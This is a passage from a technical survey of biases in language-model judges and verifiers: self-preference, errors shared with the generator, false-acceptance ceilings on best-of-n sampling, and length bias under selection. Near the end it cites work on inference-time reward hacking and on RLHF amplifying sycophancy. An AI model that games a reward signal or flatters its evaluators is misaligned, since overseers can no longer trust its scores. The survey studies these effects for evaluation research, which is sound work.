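| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, multiple choice | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B, multiple choice | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported exceeded this control. The raw measure counts every vote for an inferior answer, so a judge that chose at random would score 50%, and most of what the control removes is guesswork of this kind. Many small judges have no excess, while some large ones have an excess of about 20 points. The maths result for Qwen2.5-72B comes from only 20 problems, but its multiple-choice result, from 50, is similar.

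Self-preference also appears when the judge acts as a verifier. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges whether an answer met a single requirement that a program could check. They divided each judge's false-positive rate on its own answers by its rate on answers from unrelated models. On programming tasks, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6 for GPT-OSS-120B, and between 0.83 and 2.21 for the other ten judges. On simple instructions such as avoiding commas, nearly all the ratios were slightly above 1, but only two were statistically significant.

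GPT-5's ratio of 20 is less alarming than it sounds because it compares two small error rates, since 97% of the model's verdicts on the programming tasks were correct. The ratio may also reflect shared errors rather than favouritism. A model that misunderstood a task when writing the program could misunderstand it again when checking the result.

### Whether judges recognise their own text

One explanation for self-preference is that the judge recognises its own writing and therefore rates it higher. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested this with news summaries by Llama 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and human writers. They asked each model separately which summary in a pair was better and which one in the same pair it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy.

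Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. With 500 training examples, accuracy rose above 90%. Across the fine-tuned versions, self-preference increased linearly with the model's ability to recognise its own text.

"LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations" notes that the correlation between self-recognition and self-preference doesn't prove a cause, and there are at least two other possible explanations. One is that training on recognition created the relationship artificially. The paper's control experiments suggest it did not, because models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the length or the number of vowels in two summaries, fell on the same line. The other is that fine-tuning caused a more general change, such as greater confidence in any choice between two texts, which moved both scores together.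 The control results leave room for this explanation.

Preference may instead drive the answers about authorship. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Davidson and colleagues in which models asked to find their own answer picked the one they considered best. Panickssery and colleagues checked that fine-tuning had not made the summaries better, but a judge asked which summary was its own could still have picked the one it considered best.

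Later tests of recognition have mostly counted against the recognition account. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models tried to name which of them had written a text, and all did about as well as chance. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) describes the question as contested. But Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference was related to a judge's ability to identify its own outputs, so the recognition account can't be ruled out.

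### Preference for text the judge finds probable

Wataoka and colleagues propose a simpler cause. A judge may favour any text to which it assigns a high probability, which naturally includes its own text. The usual measure of this probability is perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a high probability to each successive word.

One study sorted pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared the judges' choices with human votes. Five of the six judges tested clearly favoured the answer with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people. At the same difference in perplexity, win rates were similar for four of the six judges whether or not a pair included the judge's own answer, so authorship seemed to have little additional effect. The main limitation is that perplexity was unavailable for GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias. The six judges were also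 small models from 2023, though Llama 2 and Llama 3 models later showed the same general preference for probable text.

Chen, Wang and colleagues found that rewriting both answers in one style reduced the excess for Llama-3.1-8B from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Either familiarity or self-recognition could explain this, because rewriting makes a judge's own text both less familiar and harder to recognise. Preference for a model's relatives is more informative, because a judge may well find a relative's wording familiar but can't recognise the answer as something it wrote. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) excluded every judge's verdicts on its own output and still found that judges favoured models from their own family. Żatuchin reports in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) that the advantage was 3.4 to 8.4 points.

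In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in wording by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions. The models then scored one another's selections on a seven-point scale. A simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

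Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. The largest gap was 1.09 points, for Kimi K2.6, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, Chae and colleagues estimated a self-preference of 0.18 points. The estimate fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges that barely distinguished between selections, with at least 81% of their ratings on each criterion falling on two neighbouring scores. Leaving out judges after the fact can skew an estimate, but a second analysis that kept all ten and allowed the bias to differ between them also found no significant average effect.

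Chae and colleagues take this as evidence against familiarity, arguing that a model's own selection should be the most familiar to it. That conclusion seems too strong, because every selection used the same prewritten sentences, so a preference for probable wording could have had little influence. Their result is at least as consistent with wording causing most of the effect.

### The conflicting results of 2026

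Żatuchin's own analysis uses data that Laurito and colleagues published in 2025. Five models wrote descriptions of products, research papers and films, and each model then chose between each of these descriptions and a human-written one. Self-preference would appear as unusually high win rates when a model judged its own descriptions.

The models agreed with one another to a striking extent. Every judge chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them only 36% of the time. A model's text did just 1.9 points better with its own judge than with the others. When Żatuchin reassigned the judges' labels in all 120 possible ways, 17 of the arrangements gave a premium at least as large, so it could easily be chance. The data would have revealed a premium of 5 points with 97% probability, but they can't rule out one of 2 or 3 points. (Żatuchin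 discloses a business interest, a company that measures how AI systems describe brands. The underlying counts are public.)

| Study | What the judges compared | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari and colleagues | Eight models' answers to a clinical question | Ranks from the seven other judges | All eight judges favoured their own, by 1.22 places on average |
| Yang, Hu and colleagues | Their own answer and an equally good one | Scores from two outside models | Eight judges positive, nine negative, three near zero |
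| Żatuchin | A model's description and a person's | Choices of the four other models | A premium of 1.9 points, compatible with zero |

The formulas do not explain the difference between the clinical study's result and Żatuchin's. Both studies compare how a model's text fares with its own judge and with the other judges, and their results can be put in roughly the same units. In the clinical study, a model's own judge places its answer 1.22 places higher in a list of eight than the other judges do, which means the answer beats an extra 17% of its seven rivals. Żatuchin's corresponding figure is 1.9 percentage points. A little of the 1.22 is an artefact, because the other judges push this answer down when they move their own answers up. Correcting for that leaves about 1.07 places, or 15 percentage points, which is still far too large to be consistent with Żatuchin's data.

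The results probably differ because the judges had different kinds of text to choose between. In Żatuchin's data, the rival was always a human text. If all five models prefer features that most model-written text shares, that shared preference would decide nearly every choice, and a judge's additional preference for its own style would hardly matter. In the clinical study, all eight answers came from models, so the shared preference cancelled out. Five of the eight models also had average ranks between 3.4 and 4.6, close enough that a small bonus can move an answer several places.

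The models and tasks differ as well. Żatuchin's five models date from 2024 or earlier. In the clinical study, two recent OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, account for much of the average bias. Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. The average bias of the six judges other than Sol and Terra is 0.77 places. When the same eight models judged simulated conversations with patients instead of single answers, the average bias was only 0.53 to 0.62 places.

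The negative results from Yang, Hu and colleagues are harder to reconcile with a study in which every judge was positive. The requirement that a judge pick its own answer in both orders may explain part of the difference. A judge can fail it by choosing the rival twice or by changing its choice when the order changes. If a judge is less consistent when its own answer is in the pair, it will look biased against itself without favouring anyone else. In Żatuchin's data, for example, order decided 72% of Llama 3.1 70B's verdicts on its own product descriptions but only 26% of its verdicts on others'. Four of the nine negative judges in the 20-judge study, including DeepSeek-R1, kept their choice when the order changed in only about a fifth of the baseline pairs or fewer.

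Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a stronger case of a judge that may underrate its own answers, because it chose them unusually rarely even though it was consistent in about 84% of its baseline pairs. But GPT-5 and Gemini had decided which answers were equal, and if they overrated Claude's answers, Claude would have been right to choose the alternatives. The clinical study has the same problem in reverse, since all seven outside judges could underrate an answer. A blinded review by physicians could help settle this, but Ansari and colleagues had not finished it.

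Self-preference varies too much across judges and tasks for these studies to be averaged into one figure. Some judges strongly favour their own answers over those of other models, but the bias can be small or absent for other judges and tasks. How a judge compares its own answers with human-written text is a particularly poor guide to how it will compare them with answers from other models.

### Telling the judge whose answer it is

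In all the results so far, the judges were not told who wrote the text they judged. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues added authorship labels. For each judge, they matched its own selections with selections by other models that it had scored almost equally without labels. They then presented each selection twice, once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", regardless of its real source.

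The label "your own selection" raised scores by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale compared with the other label. The real author made no detectable difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Six judges rated "own" selections higher and "other" selections lower than they did without labels. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores for "own" selections, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for "other" selections.

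The effect also appeared with full research proposals that another model had rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12, so greater generosity alone does not explain its effect.

Panickssery and colleagues found something similar in 2024. On one of their two sets of news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each preferred whichever summary was labeled as its own, even when the labels were false. The labels made no clear difference on the other set, and they had no clear effect on Llama 2 with either set.

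Naming the model that wrote an answer affects a judge differently from describing the answer as "your own". When Ansari and colleagues revealed who had written each clinical answer, average self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places. A name can trigger self-preference only if the judge connects it with itself, and models do not always identify themselves correctly. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to favour the name of whichever model they identified as at the time. A model's reputation can also affect how judges respond to its name. Chae and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, so that Gemini appeared to be biased against itself.

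Hiding model names is therefore unlikely to remove much self-preference, since the bias of 1.22 places arose with the names already hidden. Phrases such as "your previous answer", which are common in prompts that ask a model to improve its own draft, are a separate problem. If the same prompt attributes an alternative to someone else, the labels alone could determine the result of a close comparison.

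## Measurements of errors shared by generator and judge

A judge can accept a wrong answer because it makes the same error as the generator, even if it doesn't favour the answer's style or author. Suppose the question is how many ways six people can sit around a round table. The right answer is 120, but the generator gives 720 because it counts rotations of the same seating as different arrangements. A judge that makes the same error also gets 720 and marks the answer correct.

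The generator and judge share this error, and the usual remedies for self-preference do not correct it. Hiding the author's name or rewriting the answer in a neutral style leaves the incorrect count of 720 unchanged. A judge model from another company helps only if it counts correctly.

A judge can accept a wrong answer because it checks the answer poorly, even if it doesn't share the generator's error. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) gave 16 small judges the reference answer along with each solution, so they didn't have to solve the problems themselves. The most accurate judge, Phi-4, still returned the wrong verdict about 10% of the time. Evidence of shared error therefore has to show that two models' mistakes coincide more often than chance would predict.

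### Agreement on wrong answers

Overall agreement is a poor measure of shared errors, because two accurate models agree on most questions by both being right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On the HELM leaderboard, with 71 models, each question has three wrong options, so choosing among them at random would give 33% agreement. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, random choice would give 12.7% agreement, and the average was 42.3%.

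Models from the same company agreed more, but accuracy could matter as much or more. In Kim and colleagues' regression on the HELM data, sharing a company added 2 percentage points to a pair's agreement. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, that added about 13 points. On the HuggingFace data, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points, a shared company 7 and a shared architecture 8. Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. One pair on HELM, from Google and Writer, chose the same wrong option 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

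A second approach keeps all the questions and subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Geirhos and colleagues devised the measure, called error consistency, for image classifiers in 2020:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means both models are right or both are wrong. Two models with 80% accuracy would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions if their errors were independent. If they actually agree on 84%, their error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, halfway between independence and complete agreement.

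*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) changes this formula to create a measure called CAPA, which treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities the models give to each option instead of only their top choices. If one model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, and the other gives each 0.5, their agreement on that question is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5.

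Goel and colleagues used this measure to compare 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty probably explains little of this trend. If accurate models made similar mistakes because they missed only the hardest questions, similarity should have been much higher on harder questions, but it was only slightly higher.

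Both measures of chance assume that independent models would spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options, but exam questions often have one tempting wrong option. If that option attracts 80% of all mistakes and the other two attract 10% each, two independent models will choose the same wrong option on 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 66% of the questions they both get wrong. That is more than the average Kim and colleagues found on HELM.

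Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by estimating, for each pair among 38 models, how strongly each question's wrong options attract models in general, using only the other 36. The excess agreement was still positive on average, at 0.167 for the pairs whose writing was most alike and 0.086 for the least alike, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. They measured likeness by how well a compression program could exploit patterns common to two models' answers to unrelated prompts.

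These values suggest that much of the raw agreement comes from the questions rather than from a particular similarity between the two models. The agreement above the baseline may also come partly from the questions, since the baseline assumes that the two models fail on unrelated sets of questions. The cause matters to a user mainly when choosing a replacement judge. A judge from a different family will probably not accept mistakes peculiar to the generator's family, but it may still accept a wrong answer that looks plausible to models in general.

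### From shared mistakes to wrong verdicts

Kim and colleagues showed how shared mistakes distort an evaluation by using one model as the judge, with its answers as the key for marking every other model. Style could not bias this judge, because it compared only the chosen options. It still overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong.

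Goel and colleagues prompted nine models to judge, without a reference answer, free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions. The judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.84 with the CAPA similarity between the judge and the model it judged. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

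Accuracy could explain most of the 0.84 correlation, because accurate models deserve high scores and also resemble accurate judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and remained statistically significant for every judge. This doesn't prove that shared mistakes caused the high scores. The judges read whole answers, and models that make similar mistakes may also write alike, so similar writing could have raised the scores instead.

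### The ceiling for accepted answers

False acceptances limit the accuracy that sampling can reach, no matter how many answers are drawn. Suppose a generator answers a question correctly with probability *p*. A verifier accepts a correct answer with probability *t*, its true-positive rate, and a wrong answer with probability *f*, its false-positive rate. A program draws answers until the verifier accepts one.

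Each draw is accepted and correct with probability *pt*, and accepted and wrong with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. The program discards everything else, so only these two outcomes count, and the answer it returns is correct with probability

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose an answer is right with probability *p* = 0.3, and the verifier accepts right answers with probability *t* = 0.9 and wrong ones with probability *f*. If *f* = 0.2, an accepted answer is right with probability 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14) = 0.66. If *f* = 0.6, that probability is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.42) = 0.39, not much better than the 0.30 for a single unchecked answer. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by *t*/*f*, which is 4.5 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. If *t* and *f* are equal, acceptance does not change the odds.

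The number of draws does not appear in the formula. More draws only make it likelier that the verifier accepts something. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact chance of returning a correct answer within *N* draws: the ceiling multiplied by 1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*, where *s* is the probability that the verifier accepts a single draw. For the generator above, this gives:

| False-positive rate | 1 draw | 4 draws | 16 draws | Ceiling |
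|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

With one draw, the three verifiers are equally useful, so a small trial could easily miss the difference between them. Shared error raises *f* for a particular generator. A judge might accept 20% of most models' mistakes but 60% of the mistakes it would make itself, so its average *f* would be a poor guide to how well it verifies its own answers.

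Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, drew attention to this ceiling using software tests rather than language-model judges. They accepted any program that passed a benchmark's standard tests, then ran a much more thorough set of tests to check whether it worked. For several weaker models, the programs that passed the standard tests were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, and no amount of sampling could close that gap.

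Stroebl and colleagues' "false positive" rate is the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which differs from *f*, the share of wrong programs that are accepted. The two rates can move in opposite directions. Stroebl and colleagues found that a larger share of weaker models' accepted programs were wrong. Iyengar reanalysed the data and found that a larger share of stronger models' wrong programs were accepted, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication, but it concerns a different quantity.

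Both findings can be true, because a strong model's mistakes can be harder to catch but also much rarer. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, and the tests pass every correct program. With Iyengar's two rates for *f*, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

### Verifying one's own answers, a relative's and a stranger's

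Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how these rates depend on which model generates the answer and which model verifies it. They used 37 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 series. The nine benchmarks ranged from Sudoku and matrix multiplication to school maths, competition maths, general knowledge and graduate-level science. Each verifier wrote out its reasoning before giving its verdict.

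They distinguished three arrangements:

- **Self-verification:** a model checks its own answers.
- **Same-family verification:** a model checks answers from other sizes in its series.
- **Cross-family verification:** a model checks answers from another series. Lu and colleagues count the base and post-trained versions of a series as separate families, so some of these "strangers" are close relatives.

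To compare the arrangements, Lu and colleagues define verifier gain as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the generator's accuracy. In the example above, the gain is 0.66 − 0.30 = 0.36 with *f* = 0.2, and 0.09 with *f* = 0.6. Calculating it requires only one round of verdicts. In a check with 144 pairs of models, the generator retried until the verifier accepted an answer, up to a limit of ten attempts. The predicted gains correlated well with the measured improvements, and more closely after ten attempts than after three.

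A good correlation does not mean that the predicted gain is the right size. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of easy questions, with *p* = 0.9, and hard ones, with *p* = 0.1, and the verifier has *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3 on both. When all the verdicts are pooled, 75% of accepted answers are correct, 25 points more than the generator's 50%. But a program that samples until acceptance returns one answer to every question. It is right on 96% of the easy questions and 25% of the hard ones, an average of 61%, so the real gain is only 11 points. The pooled figure is higher because easy questions are overrepresented among the answers accepted in a single round.

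Self-verification brought the smallest gains and cross-family verification the largest. Models that were better at solving problems were also more accurate verifiers overall, but they accepted a larger share of wrong answers from themselves or their own family and a slightly smaller share from other families. Overall accuracy alone would therefore overstate how well a strong model checks its own work.

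Differences in *p* exaggerate this pattern somewhat. Most models unrelated to a strong model are weaker generators, which leave more room for improvement. A verifier with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3 raises accuracy by 27 percentage points for a generator that is right 40% of the time, but by only 6 points for one that is right 90% of the time. The false-positive rates are better evidence because they do not depend directly on *p*, though a strong model's mistakes may be harder for any verifier to detect.

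### Whether reasoning models have already checked

Lu and colleagues offer another explanation for the small gains from self-verification, which is that models trained to reason at length often check their work while solving a problem, so a separate check catches little more. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of the outputs from Qwen3 and 73% of those from DeepSeek, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 and DeepSeek also gained almost nothing from verifying themselves, while the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 gained something.

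This explanation is plausible, and it is more compatible with shared error than it first appears. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 problems right on its first attempt and can recognise 20 of its 40 mistakes. As a verifier of those attempts, it accepts the other 20 mistakes, so its false-positive rate is 50%. If it instead corrects the 20 recognisable mistakes while solving, it gets 80 problems right, and the 20 wrong answers that remain are the ones it can't recognise. Its false-positive rate rises to 100%, although it is no more lenient than before. Checking while solving therefore leaves only the errors that the model shares as solver and verifier.

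Self-checking can't be the whole explanation, however. Lu and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that post-training raised the false-positive rate in self-verification and lowered the gain for both Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Yet by their count, post-trained Qwen2.5 almost never checks its work spontaneously. The count is rough, because a model can write "wait" without checking anything. Four series of models are also too few to separate the effect of self-checking from the other differences between them.

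Early checking also doesn't explain why verifiers from other families differ from one another. Lu and colleagues converted the solutions of 12 models into numerical representations of their meaning and compared every pair. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the generator's solutions were more similar to their own, both within and across families. Across families, the verifier gain also fell as similarity rose.

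They conclude that verifiers are biased towards solutions that resemble their own. They may be right, but two solutions to one problem are also likely to look similar if they reach the same wrong result, so the correlation may exist partly because the models share errors. Tieman and Markou used the same kind of similarity, but on answers to unrelated prompts. The excess of shared failures was 0.141 for pairs with the most similar answers and 0.139 for pairs with the least similar. General similarity in meaning was therefore almost useless for choosing an independent judge.

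Gains also varied by task, and were higher in Sudoku, logic puzzles and maths than in general knowledge and science. Checking a completed Sudoku grid is easier than solving it, because the verifier only has to look at the rows, columns and boxes rather than search for a solution. Checking a factual answer takes the same knowledge as producing it, so if the generator and verifier have learnt the same falsehood, the verifier will not catch it. Gains were smaller in matrix multiplication because, although its answers are exact, the models had no shortcut for checking them.

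### The same wrong answers before different judges

A fairer test of shared error gives every judge the same set of mistakes. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verification Mirage* with six small open-weight models that answer questions about medical images. They collected 20,394 wrong answers from the six and had each model verify all of them, without telling it which model had written each answer. Their statistical model allowed for differences in how lenient the verifiers were and how convincing each generator's mistakes were.

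All six verifiers were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, with odds of acceptance 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. A verifier that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept between 78% and 93% of its own. In a smaller comparison, false acceptance was at least 22 percentage points more common on these medical questions than on general images, so the absolute rates may not carry over to other subjects.

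Self-preference could produce the same result, so Jin and colleagues ran a second test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On average across the six verifiers, a model accepted its own wrong answers 17.6 points more often than other models' wrong answers. For right answers, the gap was 10.5 points. A general preference for a model's own text would raise both gaps equally, so the extra 7.1 points suggest an effect specific to mistakes. That 7.1-point average depends heavily on Gemma-4, whose figure was 26 points. For three of the six verifiers, the figure was close to zero or negative.

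The 10.5 points may not all be self-preference either. A verifier that solves the question again tends to reach its own earlier answer, right or wrong, and accept it. Subtracting the excess for right answers may therefore remove only some of the effect of solving the problem the same way twice. The test shows that a uniform bonus can't explain all of the excess, but it doesn't cleanly separate self-preference from shared error.

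In a more direct test of the mechanism, Jin and colleagues took 1,503 wrong answers and asked the model that wrote each one to answer the question again. The model didn't see its first attempt, so it had no earlier text to recognise or prefer. The new answer repeated the original mistake or was compatible with it in 75.7% of cases, and was correct in only 8.3%. Having a judge solve the problem independently before giving a verdict, as is often advised, would usually have confirmed the mistake here.

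### Wrong answers that most judges accept

Using a different model as the judge should help if the generator's mistakes are peculiar to it. Iyengar's study gives some idea of how often other models share them. It reuses data from *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), in which Llama-3.1-70B answered each question 100 times and eight prompted open-weight judges assessed the answers. The questions include 500 competition maths problems (MATH-500) and 646 graduate-level science questions from GPQA.

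A third of the 11,015 wrong answers to the maths problems were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On average, a judge accepted about half of the wrong answers. If the judges had made independent mistakes at that rate, only about 15% of the wrong answers would have been accepted by six or more. A second judge would therefore often have repeated the first judge's mistake. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that using judges from different families did not consistently lead to different errors.

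Some of the accepted answers may be right and the answer key wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a GPQA question where the answer key lists B but all four models tested chose D, which may mean that the key is wrong. But faulty keys are unlikely to explain most of Iyengar's result. A third of 11,015 is about 3,670 answers. With 100 answers per problem, faulty keys could account for all of these only if at least 37 of the 500 maths problems had one.

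The judges shared fewer mistakes on the science questions than on the maths problems. Iyengar compared a single verdict from a randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine. On the maths problems, the majority accepted 53.4% of wrong answers instead of 50.7%, and 95.5% of right answers instead of 93.1%, so the average ceiling hardly changed. On the science questions (GPQA), the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers, and with 64 candidates per question the share of correct final answers rose by 4.8 percentage points.

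A forecast based on the judges' average error rates would have been a rise of 10.0 points on GPQA, about twice the actual rise. The judges' rates of true and false acceptance varied with question difficulty, which the averages do not show. Using rates measured separately for each question in a trial set, Iyengar forecast a rise of 4.6 points on other questions.

Averages can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of the wrong answers to one question and 10% of the wrong answers to another, with *p* = 0.3 and *t* = 0.9 for both. The ceilings are 0.30 and 0.79, or 0.55 on average, whereas the pooled false-positive rate of 50% gives 0.44. The pooled figure is too low for the pair but too high for the first question, where further sampling is useless because the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often.

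## Mathematical models of which errors grow under selection

A verifier gives all accepted answers the same score, so the highest possible score stays the same however many answers the generator draws. With a graded score, each extra candidate can raise the winning score, and the winner tends to have more of whatever raises it, including scoring errors. A simple model for calculating this increase uses only the scores, so it applies to both prompted judges and trained reward models.

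### A score with a length bias

Suppose the score for an answer is

score = Q + *b*L + noise

Here Q is the answer's true quality, L is its length and *b* is the strength of the length bias. Across the generator's answers to one prompt, Q, L and the noise vary independently, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Setting *b* = 1 means that one standard deviation of extra length raises the score as much as one standard deviation of extra quality. The winner's expected quality then takes three steps:

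1. The three variances add up to 3, so the scores have a standard deviation of √3, or 1.73.
2. The highest of *n* independent draws from a standard bell curve has an expected value κ, which Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, put at about 1.03 for 4 draws and 1.77 for 16. For 64 draws it is 2.34. The expected winning score is √3 × κ.
3. Quality, length and noise contribute equally to the variance, so on average each accounts for a third of any score. The winner's expected quality is therefore κ/√3, and so is its expected excess length.

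| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Winner's excess length | Quality with perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.78 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 3.06 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 4.06 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 2.34 |

The winner's quality still rises with more candidates, but more slowly than it would without the bias. Each additional candidate also adds less. Going from 4 candidates to 16 raises the winner's quality by 0.43, while going from 16 to 64 raises it by only 0.33.

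For other bias strengths *b*, the winner's quality is κ/√(2 + *b*²), and its excess length is *b* times its quality. With 16 candidates and *b* = 0.5, the winner's quality is 1.18 and its excess length is 0.59. With *b* = 2, these become 0.72 and 1.44.

In this model, averaging many scores for the same answer removes the noise but not the length bias, so the judge applies that bias more consistently. With 16 candidates, averaging raises the winner's quality from 1.02 to 1.25, but it also raises the winner's excess length to 1.25. Removing the length bias and leaving the noise would raise quality by the same amount, with no excess length.

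In this model, the share of the possible improvement that selection achieves equals the correlation between score and quality among answers to the same prompt. In the table, that share is 1/√3, or 58%. For the GPT-5 judge that Landesberg tested, the model predicts 27%, somewhat more than the 21% it achieved. Landesberg's scores had many ties and were far from a bell curve, which could explain the shortfall.

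### The winner's curse

In an auction where nobody knows what an item is worth, the highest bidder has usually overestimated it. This is called the winner's curse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) applies the term to best-of-n selection, where the highest-scoring candidate is likely to be one that the judge has overrated.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that an option chosen for its high estimate will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their example, which the reference entry *Optimizer's curse* repeats, three options are all worth exactly zero. If the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. An inflated winning score therefore does not by itself show that the judge is biased.

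Scoring the winner a second time can help separate the two causes. In the model with 16 candidates, the winner's first score averages 3.06. Its quality and length are the same the second time but the noise is new and averages zero, so the second score averages 2.04. This fall is called regression to the mean. The second score still exceeds the true quality by 1.02, all of it from length. (If the judge runs with the randomness of sampling turned off, it may simply return the same score, and the test reveals nothing.)

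Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When quality follows a bell curve and the error is independent of it and also follows one, the expected quality of an answer is a fixed fraction of its score's distance from the average:

fraction = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

The fraction is one third here and can never be negative, so a higher score always means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues observed a decline in true quality with trained reward models. That decline must come from errors that break these assumptions.

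Hu and Tang tested the rule on something close to best-of-n. Their system scored four rewritten instructions for a Qwen model on a small set of test questions and kept the best. The questions had known answers, so the system needed no judge or reward model. They then measured how much of the winner's lead over the average candidate remained on other questions. With 16 test questions, between 1% and 51% of the lead remained, depending on the setting. Across nine settings and various numbers of questions, the bell-curve model's predictions of this share were off by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The model overestimated the share when a few rewrites were disastrous, because those few made the candidates look more varied than most of them were.

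### Traits that collect at the top

Selection also increases traits that the judge doesn't reward, if they are positively correlated with something it does reward. Suppose the number of bullet points has a correlation of 0.5 with length and none with quality or noise. The winner among 16 candidates then has 0.51 standard deviations more bullet points than average, which is half its excess in length. A trait unrelated to the score stays at its average. *Exact Bayes Regret and Asymptotic Optimality in High-Dimensional Gaussian Bandits* (2026) proves that when candidates have any number of independent, normally distributed features, picking the top candidate shifts the features' average values only in the direction that the score measures.

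Real scores need not follow bell curves, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a formula that doesn't require them to. Let *u* be the share of the generator's answers that score no higher than a given answer. Then, for any trait,

average among winners − average among all answers = *n* × covariance of the trait with *u*^(*n*−1)

Best-of-*n* selection makes an answer *n* × *u*^(*n*−1) times as common as it was, where *u* is the fraction of answers that score lower. This result was stated for reward models, but it holds for any fixed score without ties. With 64 candidates, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes 34 times as common, while one at the 90th percentile becomes about one-twelfth as common. With many candidates, the outcome therefore depends on which traits are frequent among the very highest-scoring answers, and a trait's average effect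 on the score can be a poor guide to that.

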